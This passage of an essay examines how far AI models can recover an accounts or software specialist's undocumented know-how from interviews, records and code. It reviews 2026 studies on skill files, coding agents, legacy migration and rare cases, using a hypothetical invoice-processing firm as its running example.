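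### Asking the staff, and finding whom to ask

Some know-how is hard to collect because it is scattered among colleagues. The interviewing agent that Zuin and colleagues tested in simulated companies was designed for this. One employee starts out knowing every fact about a data table, and the facts then spread through the company like an infection. Each person who learns a fact becomes less likely to pass it on as time goes by, at a rate of

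β(t) = β₀e^(−γt)

where β₀ is the initial rate and γ sets how fast it falls. After that, the agent has to reassemble the facts by talking to people, and after every answer it gives its own description of the table a mark out of ten.

The agent needed about 32 conversations on average when facts spread slowly and 16 when they spread easily. Its final descriptions were also better in companies with many informal contacts. Such an agent therefore does best where colleagues have already told each other most of what they know. The specialist, by contrast, never told anyone what she knew about the haulier.

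The agent mentioned every column in 94.9% of runs, but its finished descriptions were less impressive. A model that compared them with the originals gave them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent's average mark for its own work fell from 7.43 to 6.75 when it could see the original, so it had somewhat overestimated how complete the work was. A real firm has no original to compare with. Zuin and colleagues did not have anyone use the descriptions to do a job. They have begun to try the agent on real employees at Kunumi, the company where they work, and mention better documentation as a preliminary result, but give no figures.

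An interviewer saves a lot of time if it knows whom to ask. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) tested whether models could tell who knew what from 27,188 messages that 43 people had sent on Slack, a workplace chat service, over seven and a half years. Seven models picked out terms such as technologies and methods from the messages and estimated how well each person knew them. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge of the same terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the estimates.

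The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average, and the GPT models by about 33. The estimates tended to be poor for people who had written almost nothing, but they were no better for people with thousands of messages than for people with a moderate number. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of the chat was greetings, thanks and scheduling, and that people know many things they rarely write about at work.

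Even these errors are hard to interpret. Watanabe and Ishimaru do not report how far off a crude guess would have been, such as giving everyone the same rating, so the messages may have done little to bring the error down to 21 points. The participants' own ratings may also be wrong. They rated only terms that a model had already found, so the study could not detect anything they knew but had never typed. At best, a new clerk could use such a system to find out that the specialist understands fuel surcharges, but would still have to ask her what she knows about them.

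### Attempts inside firms

Tests in real firms are fewer and smaller. One of the more detailed took place at the engineering company Siemens, where Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, 2026) interviewed two experts for 60 to 90 minutes each. One knew a program that engineers use to search for better designs, such as a lighter car battery, and the other knew how to present data. The researchers put the experts' rules into an agent that draws charts of the program's results. One rule was to draw a dashed line for any quantity that is still changing, because that means the search is not finished.

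Twelve evaluators gave the agent's charts an average score of 2.60 out of 3 across five scenarios. Charts from a similar system that could search manuals and code examples, but did not have the rules, scored 0.85. In one case that system put 14 quantities on a single axis, which made the chart unreadable. Two short interviews therefore made a large difference, although the study tested the agent with only one intended user, a non-expert.

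Siemens's experts could state their rules, and the researchers say these needed no interpretation. So the study shows that undocumented knowledge can be easy to collect, but not that a model can find what experts cannot say. The agent could not yet detect outliers that a human expert's chart made obvious, such as a battery design that used aluminium for most of its parts and had no glue. In another scenario, its chart was less insightful than the expert's because the agent made a poorer choice of designs to compare.

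Meta (2026) took the knowledge from files instead of interviews. More than 50 specialised agents read over 4,100 files belonging to one of its data-processing systems and wrote 59 short guides for other agents. They also recorded more than 50 "non-obvious patterns" in the design. Meta describes this as knowledge that had existed only in engineers' heads, but the agents found it by reading files, so the files must already have contained traces of it. The guides now cover every module of the code, up from 5%, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the engineers' knowledge they contain.

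There is much more interest in the idea than evidence for it. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a free program that turns a departing colleague's documents, emails and chat messages into a skill file. The program keeps the colleague's working methods separate from their way of speaking, so a firm can use the methods alone. By late May 2026, about 18,500 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the files improve anyone's work, and they explicitly do not claim that the files reproduce a person faithfully. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a system for keeping the knowledge of experts who leave energy companies, but so far only proposes a way to evaluate it.

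### Knowing the steps and doing the job

The tutoring steps begin with "Identify the Student's Mistake". Much of a tutor's skill lies in doing this, and the list does not explain how. When a child says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99, an experienced teacher may guess what went wrong, while a novice with the same list may have no idea. Similarly, a rule to hold any invoice that looks forged correctly describes what the specialist does, but a clerk who cannot spot the forgery cannot apply it. A model can therefore list an expert's steps accurately without explaining how to carry out the difficult one.

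Kassis tried to measure that difficult part separately. The mimeo program collects a public figure's essays, talks and interviews and writes a skill file from them. Kassis tested whether files on four people helped an agent recall what each person had said, sound like that person and make better decisions. Recall improved. The agent answered all 20 obscure questions correctly with the file and at most 10 from memory. But the questions came from the same material as the file, and a keyword search of that material got 15 to 17 right.

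The results for decisions were uninformative because the agent scored 94% to 100% on 16 new problems that called for the person's principles, both with and without the file, so the file could hardly have improved the score. Kassis suggests a better test for a file that comes from interviewing or observing an expert. Researchers would set aside later cases and compare the agent's choices with the expert's, including which cues each notices and when each decides to stop. In the accounts department, those cases would be next month's invoices, especially the ones that look fine to everyone but the expert.

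Written steps can help an agent. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 8,769 trial runs from SkillsBench, the benchmark on which human-curated skill files raised agents' success rates. The benefit shrank from 17.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they excluded problems with the benchmark's grading. It was uneven across tasks, with a statistically clear gain on 30 of 83 and a statistically clear loss on none.

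The gains are smaller when a model has to work out the steps from records. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write skills from records of its own earlier attempts at customer and staff support tasks, such as changing a hotel booking. These records probably contained less expertise than records of experienced staff would. Without skills, the model completed 48.9% of the tasks. The best kind of skill added 3.8 points, but writing it required both successful and failed attempts, each labelled as such. Without the labels, the gain from the same records fell to 1.0 point, which could be chance. The specialist's invoices mostly lack such labels too.

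Extracted skills may also leave out some of what an expert knows about handling problems, which is mainly what she is paid for. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) compares handwritten skill files with files generated from recordings of computer use. The handwritten ones contain more rules for checking the work and recovering from errors. The handwritten instructions for updating an IT support ticket, for example, include verifying the record number after opening the ticket. Recordings of routine work contain many examples of the normal procedure and few of it going wrong, which may be why a model learns the normal procedure more easily.

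The evidence that models can discover know-how is good where people could have stated it themselves if somebody had asked the right question or arranged their answers in a more usable form, but much thinner where the expert cannot put it into words. The study of the Chinese logistics auditors came closer to showing the latter than the tutoring study did, but its corrected rules did not improve decisions on new cases. For a convincing result, a model would have to extract a rule from decisions that experts make well but explain badly, such as the hold on the forged invoice. Somebody without the expert's experience would then have to use that rule to catch the next forgery.

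## How much of a software specialist's knowledge is in the code?

Software should be the easiest case for the argument that a model can learn a specialist's know-how from work records. The accounts specialist's decisions leave only a "hold" or "pay" beside each invoice, so a model has to guess how she reached them. A program contains every step it carries out, and anyone can run it on a new input to see what happens. Programmers also keep a version history, which lists every change (a commit) with its date, author and usually a short message. If a model can't recover what a programmer knows from all this, it will probably do worse in departments with poorer records.

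### A strange rounding rule

Suppose the packaging-machinery firm employs a programmer who has maintained its payments program for fifteen years. Most suppliers give a 2% discount for early payment, which the program calculates on the invoice total and rounds to the nearest cent. For one supplier of ball bearings, it calculates the discount on each line and rounds each result down to the cent. On an invoice with 40 lines of €12.70, this gives a discount of €10.00 instead of €10.16.

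The programmer knows why. In 2017 the supplier sued the firm for deducting too much, and they settled. The firm has to round every line in the supplier's favour until their supply contract ends. A lawyer explained this in an email to the finance director, who told the programmer in person.

A model can learn a lot about the rule without that email. The code shows which invoices the rule affects and how. A test that expects €10.00 shows that the result is deliberate. The version history gives the date and the programmer's message, "Change rounding for supplier 214". In the review comments, a colleague asked why the program didn't use its normal discount function, and the programmer replied that this supplier was different. An incident report from 2020 suggests that the rule matters to the supplier, who complained when an update accidentally restored the normal rounding.

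None of these records mentions the settlement. A model asked to explain the rule might write that it stops small rounding errors from adding up, which is plausible but wrong. A search of the firm's email could find the real reason if it covered the finance director's mailbox. If the lawyer had telephoned instead, the search would not find it.

Nobody needs to know the reason for the rule as long as nothing changes. But when the firm signs a new contract with the supplier, the programmer knows that the rule can be deleted. A model that has information only about what the rule does has no good grounds for keeping or deleting it.

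### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, meaning the knowledge a person needs to do something well, explain it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, justify how it is written, and find a good way to change the program when the world changes. Naur held that documents can never fully convey this theory.

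His main evidence concerned a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A had written it, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and a lot of written discussion of the design. Even so, it repeatedly proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, instead of using facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without group A's help, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

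So the documents contained the relevant facts, but group B failed to see that they applied. Naur thought that no document could prevent this. He argued that to change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can for faces or tunes. He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running. He called reviving the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", so he thought employers could not treat programmers as easily replaceable.

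Naur's argument about rules is much weaker now, because language models pick up resemblances without anyone stating the criteria. But this ability doesn't help with facts that never reached the code, such as the settlement. Naur also made a milder claim, that reviving a theory would be costly and might produce one that differs from the original. Recent work with agents allows a partial test of both claims.

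### What agents learn from reading and running code

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on specialised tasks from real software projects. An agent based on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 19.1% of them. When the researchers also gave it all the existing code that a correct solution would use, its success rate rose by only about a fifth.

One task was to write the function that sets up a document-search system. The agent's version ran without errors but failed every test. Among other things, it didn't add its language model to the shared list where other parts of the program look for it. If the model isn't there, they silently switch to a default one. No comment or document mentioned this, and nothing in the agent's reasoning suggested that it had noticed anything missing.

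Jiang and colleagues then let the agent practise. They deleted the body of an existing function, had the agent rewrite it, and ran both versions on the same inputs. Wherever the outputs differed, the agent revised its version, for up to three rounds, and then wrote notes on what it had learned. In later tasks, these notes appeared automatically whenever the agent opened related code. Its success rate rose to 32.1%. With GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 16.0% to 42.8%, but with Qwen3.6-Plus it rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

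Jiang and colleagues' agent recovered this knowledge from the code and the way the code behaved. This suggests that the conventions were hard to notice but present in the software, although the paper describes the knowledge as existing only in developers' minds. Even notes that came from reading alone, without practice, produced about two thirds of the full gain, raising the success rate to 27.5%.

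Meta found similar traps when its agents read the company's private data-processing system. Some values in the code are labelled "deprecated", which normally means that programmers should stop using them and may eventually delete them, but deleting these would break compatibility with older versions. In early tests on six tasks, agents needed about 40% fewer steps when they had Meta's guides. Getting guidance on complex procedures used to take about two days of research and talking to engineers, and now takes about 30 minutes. These figures measure effort and don't show whether the finished code was right.

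Some of coding agents' failures come from weak programming rather than missing knowledge. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that files of project notes brought no benefit, and examined attempts that had failed only one to four tests. In one, the program needed to renew a login before it expired, but the agent's version tried again only after the login had failed. A better programmer would have avoided this without special knowledge of the project, and a better model may too. Meta's engineers, responding to similar findings, argue that such notes are redundant for famous public projects, which models already know from training, but not for private code.

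Agents that can use a program but not read its code miss most of the details. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026) had five leading systems rebuild 54 websites and Android apps after operating them through the screen. The best system fully reproduced only 22.9% of the hidden requirements, partly because agents never came across some features. An agent exploring the payments program this way would discover the rounding rule only if it happened to enter an invoice for ball bearings.

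### Moving old systems to new languages

Many firms depend on programs whose developers have left or soon will. Much of this software is in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. Nearly 40% of banks still rely on it, according to an OpenAI figure that 24matins reported in *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). The developers of these systems are retiring, and *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) warns that firms cannot trust a model's translations without extensive checking. Models have also had less training in COBOL, because programmers have published so little of it (*SEDCoT*, 2026).

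The newest models have improved a lot. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* that they mostly pass OpenAI's own migration tests, but considers it harder to preserve business logic, arithmetic precision and a system's everyday behaviour. The rounding rule involves all three.

The most detailed evidence from a working business system concerns another old language, Visual Basic 6. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, translate 12 features of a system for managing shopping malls. Alves, who maintains the system, first listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code. The agent had one attempt at each feature, with no human corrections. It reproduced 70% of the listed items in just under an hour, for about $50. It reproduced 92% of the items in simple features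 but only 47% in complex ones.

Of the 100 items the agent got wrong, it had left out 94, even though it had the old code, and implemented the other six badly. In the old system, for example, saving a large purchase request sends an email to the managers who have to approve it. The new version saved the request but never sent the email. The agent did best where the rules were together in well-organised files, and worst where programmers had scattered them among the on-screen forms.

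This looks rather like Naur's group B, which also had the facts in front of it. But such omissions should become rarer with better models, and with the repeated attempts and tests that Alves and colleagues deliberately left out. Moreover, somebody who knew the system drew up the checklist, and a firm whose maintainers have gone would have to find the 331 items itself before it could tell which were missing.

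A translation can also be correct without helping anyone understand the program. Programmers call a line-by-line conversion of COBOL into the newer language Java "JOBOL". *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes an IBM tool that tries to avoid this by first designing a new structure for the whole program. The tool then translates each part and generates tests to compare the old and new versions. Such tests can confirm that the new version keeps the rounding rule, but not that the firm still needs it.

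PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that Cisco, the network equipment maker, plans to replace nearly all its old code within two years, with no limit on AI spending.

### Do the records contain the reasons?

A program has to follow its conventions, so an agent can discover them by running it. The reasons behind the program may leave no such trace. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched for reasons in the messages, discussions and comments linked to 63 commits from five open-source projects. They found the aim of the change for 61 commits, but the need for it for only 34 and the alternatives the developers had considered for only 9. They found no constraints that had limited the choice of solution, such as the settlement over ball bearings, for any of the 63.

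The different kinds of record contributed different things. The table gives the number of sentences of each type that they found.

| Record | Aim of the change | Why it was needed | Alternatives considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 68 | 14 | 0 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add a change) | 61 | 28 | 5 |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) | 7 | 39 | 12 |
| Code reviews | 0 | 0 | 3 |
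| Comments and documentation in the code | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The message on one commit to OkHttp, a program for network connections, was little more than "Dropping ALPN support". ALPN is a way for two computers to agree on how to communicate. Readers had to open the linked issues to learn that the feature could crash the program on certain Android phones and that the developers had considered some workarounds.

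Sun and colleagues also built a tool that collects such sentences and summarises them. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, although about half of the sentences it selected were irrelevant. Twelve programmers who tried the summaries considered them useful. But the tool can only collect recorded reasons, and for 29 of the 63 commits nobody had recorded why the change was needed. A firm might do better, because it could also search its chat messages and meeting transcripts, which the study did not include.

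When a model has only the commit, it often gives no reason for the change. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) asked four models to describe 30 design decisions that developers had documented elsewhere. One of the researchers read all the answers from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, and found that many described what had changed but not why. For a change to Hadoop, which spreads computing work over many machines, Gemini listed the pieces of code involved but not the locking problem that had prompted the change. Showing it examples of good descriptions made its answers shorter but didn't improve their explanations of why the changes were made.

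The study is small, and Karan and colleagues checked whether an answer gave a reason, not whether the reason was correct, so the study can't show how often a model invents a plausible reason, as in the rounding example. They expect the problem to persist as models improve, because the reason is usually outside the commit.

### What only the team knows

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed another 80. One interviewee explained that when code looks odd, a programmer asks the developer who wrote it, "but the model has no way to ask". Some teams now write recurring knowledge of this kind into skill files, and others have the agent stop and refer the question to a person. More than 80% of survey respondents rated each approach effective. Referring questions to a person works only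 if the agent notices that it lacks information, which the agent in the document-search task did not, and if somebody who knows the answer still works at the organisation.

*The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks an agent to configure software on a new group of machines. The agent can read some settings in the code and get others by inspecting the machines, but only the team that enlarged the system last Tuesday knows about certain changes. An engineer who has just been in a meeting about those changes will tell the agent, and the task succeeds. Without that information, the agent relies on outdated documentation, and the result may fail without anyone noticing.

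Plans can be just as hard to see in the code. The payments program might have a currency field that always contains "EUR". An agent tidying up the code could reasonably delete it, but the programmer added it because the firm hopes to buy from Poland next year. She also remembers a shared discount table that the team rejected in 2019. The code contains no trace of it because nobody built it, so an agent might well propose it again.

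There may be no one who can explain newer code. Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for what builds up when teams accept AI-written code before anyone understands it. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Nobody has a theory of such a program in Naur's sense, so the firm has no theory to lose or recover.

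### Starting again

Naur advised throwing away a dead program and letting a new team solve the problem afresh. Agents reduce the work this takes, and one interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study suggests keeping only the specifications, tests and infrastructure and generating new code from them when necessary.

In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can be rebuilt from specifications derived from its old code. A model wrote design documents for 29 software libraries, and an agent then rebuilt each library from those documents, a description of its interface and some of its tests. The rebuilt libraries passed only about a third of the remaining tests, and did no better when the agent had the full set of documents than when it had only a general description of what the library was for. The full documents did bring the structure closer to the original,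 from 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so they conveyed some of the design but little of the exact behaviour. A payments program rebuilt this way would probably lose its rounding rule unless the firm had kept the test for it.

People who build tools for agents disagree about where a program's theory should now be kept. Agents retain nothing between sessions unless someone gives them notes. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) concludes that the theory has to exist outside anyone's mind, mainly in the code, where people can inspect it and machines can check it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) also starts from the premise that models learn nothing in use, but concludes that the programmer must hold the theory in mind.

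A single comment would have been enough to explain the rounding rule: "Legal settlement with supplier 214, delete when the supply contract ends." The programmer could have written it in a minute in 2017, but an agent that has only the code today cannot work out why the rule exists or when to delete it.

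## What do the records leave out?

One answer is that they leave out tacit knowledge altogether. In *AI can't have tacit knowledge*, an essay for the software company Zoho, Akileish R (2026) argues that training data contains only what people have put into words and recorded, which makes it explicit knowledge "by definition". On this view, tacit knowledge comes from lived experience, which no software has, so a model will never acquire the accounts specialist's know-how, however capable it becomes and however much the firm records.

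The argument wrongly equates recording something with stating it. The firm's records show that the specialist put the forged invoice on hold, although nobody has stated what was wrong with it. Her decision is evidence of the know-how she used, and with enough such decisions, a model can try to infer that know-how.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much models can learn from human judgements beyond what anyone can put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had judged in the normal course of events, such as research papers that a conference had accepted or rejected. They used language models to search for criteria that separated the successful texts from the rest, and to score every text on those criteria. They then compared a model that predicted the judgements from these scores alone with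 one that had also trained directly on the texts and judgements. The second model predicted the judgements better in all seven fields. In mathematics, the stated criteria missed between 8% and 26% of the preference that the second model could predict, depending on the task. Fiction and peer review had the largest gaps.

The search might have missed some criteria. To estimate how much those would add, Spangher and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to count fish: if nearly every fish in a new catch already has a mark, few unmarked fish remain. They also screened out cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day somebody posted a text. They claim only to have ruled out several other explanations for the remaining gap, not to have shown that it is tacit knowledge. But the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement, as one would expect if some of it were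 collective tacit knowledge. Giving more weight to the stated criteria also made a model lose more of the unstated preference. A firm that turns the specialist's decisions into a skill file might therefore lose something that fine-tuning would keep.

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that language models must contain tacit knowledge. If people could write down everything a language model does as readable rules, the result would be an expert system. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so the advantage of language models must lie in something that readable rules cannot capture. But Cheng compares language models only with the expert systems that engineers have managed to build, which leaves open whether a better set of rules could match them.

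*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies a stricter test from the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if the same internal state produces its behaviour in all the cases the rule covers. A model that had memorised each of the haulier's invoices separately would fail, even if all its answers were right. The paper concludes that models could pass, and that preliminary evidence suggests some have.

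Models can therefore hold some tacit knowledge, but they can infer only know-how that affected something in the records.

### When two rules fit the same records

Even then, the records may not determine which rule the specialist was following. Suppose the firm has only just begun to buy from abroad, and all its new suppliers are foreign. She has held every invoice from them. "Hold invoices from new suppliers" and "hold invoices from foreign suppliers" fit her decisions equally well. Two years later, an invoice arrives from a Czech conveyor-belt maker that has become a regular supplier. It would be paid under the first rule but held under the second.

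The firm could not choose between the two rules by collecting another ten thousand invoices with the same coincidence or by testing the rules on invoices it had set aside, because both rules would fit every invoice. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that any finite series of examples fits more than one rule. In practice, such coincidences are rarely perfect, but an invoice has dozens of features, so many rules may fit almost equally well.

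A more capable model could make a better guess. It might infer that a supplier's newness probably matters more than its nationality, because fraudsters often pose as new suppliers. But the specialist may have been checking the tax treatment, which depends on the country. The firm can settle the question by asking her, or by showing her an invoice from a new domestic supplier and seeing what she does.

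### Bodily skill

A warehouse foreman can often tell that a bundle of steel is short from how the forklift handles when he lifts it. The accounts department's records contain only his conclusion, if he mentions it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) include dexterity and perception among the main limits to what AI can codify. They write that people are still better than machines at folding laundry or buttoning a shirt, and often at reading faces and voices. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also lists household tasks among those where people outperform robots.

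An interview would recover little of the foreman's skill. Cheng explains why with an ancient Chinese story about a butcher, Cook Ding. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the previous cut. These also depend on one another, so Ding can't reduce his skill to a list of instructions. But robots don't need such a list, and Cheng notes that their recent progress has come from imitation and trial and error. Video and force measurements would therefore help, provided the model also had a machine to practise with.

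The firm may not need to copy the skill. Scales at the loading bay would show whether the steel was short, even if no one learned what the foreman feels.

### Trust and personal relationships

The owner of the small foundry tells the specialist when he is short of cash, because she has never used it against him. Recording their calls would capture what he says, but it would not make him tell anyone else, and it might lead him to stop telling her.

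The conversations in which scientists form many of their judgements also depend on trust. Collins and Thorne accept that a model able to follow speech might one day join a group of experts and learn from it, but they doubt that listening would be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to understand their field, but says he still lacks something they use in their judgements because he never served a general apprenticeship in physics. A model has read far more physics than he has, so it is hard to know how far his experience applies to a model.

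Recordings and interviews can therefore recover what she knows about the owner, such as which subjects to avoid, but they can't transfer his willingness to confide in her. A more capable model would still have to earn his trust, as a new colleague would. ITPro's *Maintaining institutional memory is hard enough* goes further and says that a chatbot cannot maintain a relationship with a client, but offers no evidence. Some suppliers might be happy to deal with an agent that always answers and pays on time.

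### Facts that change by the hour

Whether to hold the steel invoice depends partly on how much steel the production team needs this afternoon. Hayek thought no central planner could collect such facts in time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that companies now collect many of them automatically. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which stock was left over, or which customer always bought peppermint ice cream. Walmart's executives, with detailed till data, may now know more than the shopkeeper.

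The best remedy is to record more. The firm could connect the production schedule and the loading-bay scales to its payments system. An agent could also check with the foreman every morning, which would be tedious for a person but takes an agent almost no effort. A more capable model would not help without these facts, because nobody can deduce from old invoices that a machine broke down at noon.

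Somebody still has to decide in advance which facts to collect. This works when the same facts matter every day. But during a port strike or a sudden shortage, the important fact may be one that no sensor measures. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that decisions made on the spot may have an advantage in turbulent times.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

The legal settlement behind the programmer's rounding rule is one reason the records leave out. tianpan.co's *Your RAG Knows the Docs. It Doesn't Know What Your Engineers Know* (2026) gives other examples of missing knowledge, such as why a payment service retries failed payments in an unusual pattern and which vendor never to call on a Friday. An interview can easily recover this knowledge while the person who has it still works there. IDC (2026), a market research firm, recommends collecting it continuously through feedback and human review.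 For example, the payments system could prompt the specialist for a reason whenever she overrides it, while she still remembers it.

Sometimes the records leave out the reason for a practice because nobody knows it. Collins and Thorne give an example from the laser builders of the early 1970s. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, and anyone working only from circuit diagrams would put it on the bench. Lasers built that way didn't work. Teams that had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the laser, and their lasers might work. The frame shortened a wire, which reduced its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current), but many of these scientists used the frame without understanding this.

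An interviewer would have learned only that this was how they mounted it. A photograph and a good knowledge of electronics would have been more useful, so a capable model might have found the reason before most of the scientists did. General knowledge would not help with the rounding rule.

### Arrangements that people keep off the record

People leave some things unwritten on purpose. ITPro's article says that many disabled employees get the adjustments they need through a handshake agreement with their manager, because disability is treated with suspicion in formal procedures. The consultancy EY describes a compliance analyst who phones the regional lead about a problem because she knows the official route leads to an overwhelmed team. In the accounts department, the buyer and a supplier of screws might have agreed to ignore each other's mistakes below €50, an arrangement neither wants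 to explain to an auditor.

Recording more is the least promising way to close this gap, because employees who know the firm is recording them can talk elsewhere. Interviews work only if employees trust the interviewer, and they will probably give the official version to an agent that reports to management. They may also withhold know-how to protect their jobs.

A capable model could infer some unwritten arrangements from their effects. If the firm has let 200 small errors in its screw supplier's invoices pass and queried every larger one, the model could easily guess the largest error the firm will accept. But writing that limit into a skill file would make paying wrong invoices an official policy, which the firm would have to defend or stop.

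### Problems that somebody prevented

The better the specialist is at preventing a problem, the less evidence of it the records contain. Every January, she reminds a maker of electric motors to deduct the firm's annual rebate from its next invoice. The supplier used to forget, but its invoices have been correct for the past eight years. A model that processed them would reasonably classify the supplier as needing no attention. If the firm acted on that, it would probably lose the rebate in the first January after she left.

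If she sends the reminder by email, the model at least has a record of it. That record doesn't show whether the reminder matters, because it includes no recent January without one. The specialist may not know either, so an interview could just pass on an old habit. The firm needs a comparison, such as a year when she was ill, or it could deliberately skip the reminder and see what happens. Skipping it would do little harm if only a small rebate were at stake, but it would be reckless for a safety check.

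A more capable model might suggest this experiment, or flag that a reminder repeated for eight years may have a purpose. But if she mentions the rebate by telephone, the model has no record of it to use.

### Rare cases

Even perfect records would contain few examples of the cases that matter most. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 990 are routine and 10 are unusual. A model that processes all the routine invoices and half the unusual ones correctly is 99.5% accurate. If each error costs €20,000, the firm still loses €100,000 a month.

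A second model wrongly holds ten routine invoices but gets every unusual one right. Its accuracy is 99.0%, and if each wrongly held invoice costs €50 in staff time, its errors cost €500 a month. The firm should prefer this model, even though the other one is more accurate.

Training is difficult for the same reason. Ten unusual invoices a month make 120 a year, but if they are of 30 different kinds, a year's data contains only about four examples of each. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this the long tail. They cite research in which people kept an advantage over AI in diagnosing rare diseases, and add that people often need fewer examples than AI does. A toddler, for instance, may recognise elephants after seeing a couple of pictures. But the two expect these limits to shrink as AI systems gather data on rarer cases and generalise better from few examples. People would then keep an advantage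 only in ever rarer and more idiosyncratic cases.

Evidence from 2026 supports much of this reply. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the player has to work out even the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to that software and reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publication. But a firm would use such software too, so the higher score is relevant. The result is also hard to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's view that models improve mainly because people have written more for them to learn from.

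Games may be a poor guide to office work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the model a genuine advance but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Medicine is a closer comparison. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, chosen by doctors because each contained something likely to defeat pattern matching. The systems passed only 21% of the evaluations. All seven failed the same 11 cases, often by making the same mistake, such as missing a second fracture in a hip X-ray. A firm therefore can't assume that a second model will catch the first one's errors. The failing answers also expressed no uncertainty, which would make it hard to pass only the doubtful invoices to a person.

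Sharma and colleagues chose cases that would be difficult for models, so their result doesn't show how models do on unusual cases in general. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a medical AI system called Doctorina had a larger lead over physicians on complex cases. Its first diagnosis was right in 83.5% of the simplest cases and 80.0% of the most complex, while the physicians' accuracy fell from 63.9% to 36.7%. However, the most complex group had only 15 cases, and complex cases aren't necessarily rare. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) examined rarity and found that models did not do markedly worse on cases that physicians considered rarer or more difficult. The models' main weakness seemed to be planning and deciding what further evidence to get.

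For rare diseases, that evidence often exists, because a disease that one doctor sees once in a career may have hundreds of published cases. *AI agents in clinical practice* reports that DeepRare, an agent that consults medical guidelines and genetic databases, reached 70.6% accuracy across 3,604 patients. But nobody has published anything about the foundry's habits, so a better model can't look them up.

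Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's reply is therefore stronger for cases that are rare in one firm but familiar elsewhere, such as a common type of invoice fraud, than for cases that depend on the firm's own history. An agent can also find out what a button in a game does by pressing it, but if the foundry suddenly changes its bank account, the agent can't pay in €20,000 to find out who receives it. It has to recognise that the invoice doesn't contain the answer and telephone somebody who knows.

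## Can a firm then do without the specialist?

A firm can try to manage without its accounts specialist in two ways. It can hire a less experienced clerk and give him a model for advice, or it can have an agent process the invoices alone. The best evidence on advised beginners comes from a real workplace, but the workers there used an early model. The evidence on agents working alone is much newer, but most of it comes from test projects.

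### Beginners with a model to advise them

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of which the worker spent finding out what was wrong. In this kind of work, top performers often ask more questions before they offer a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem.

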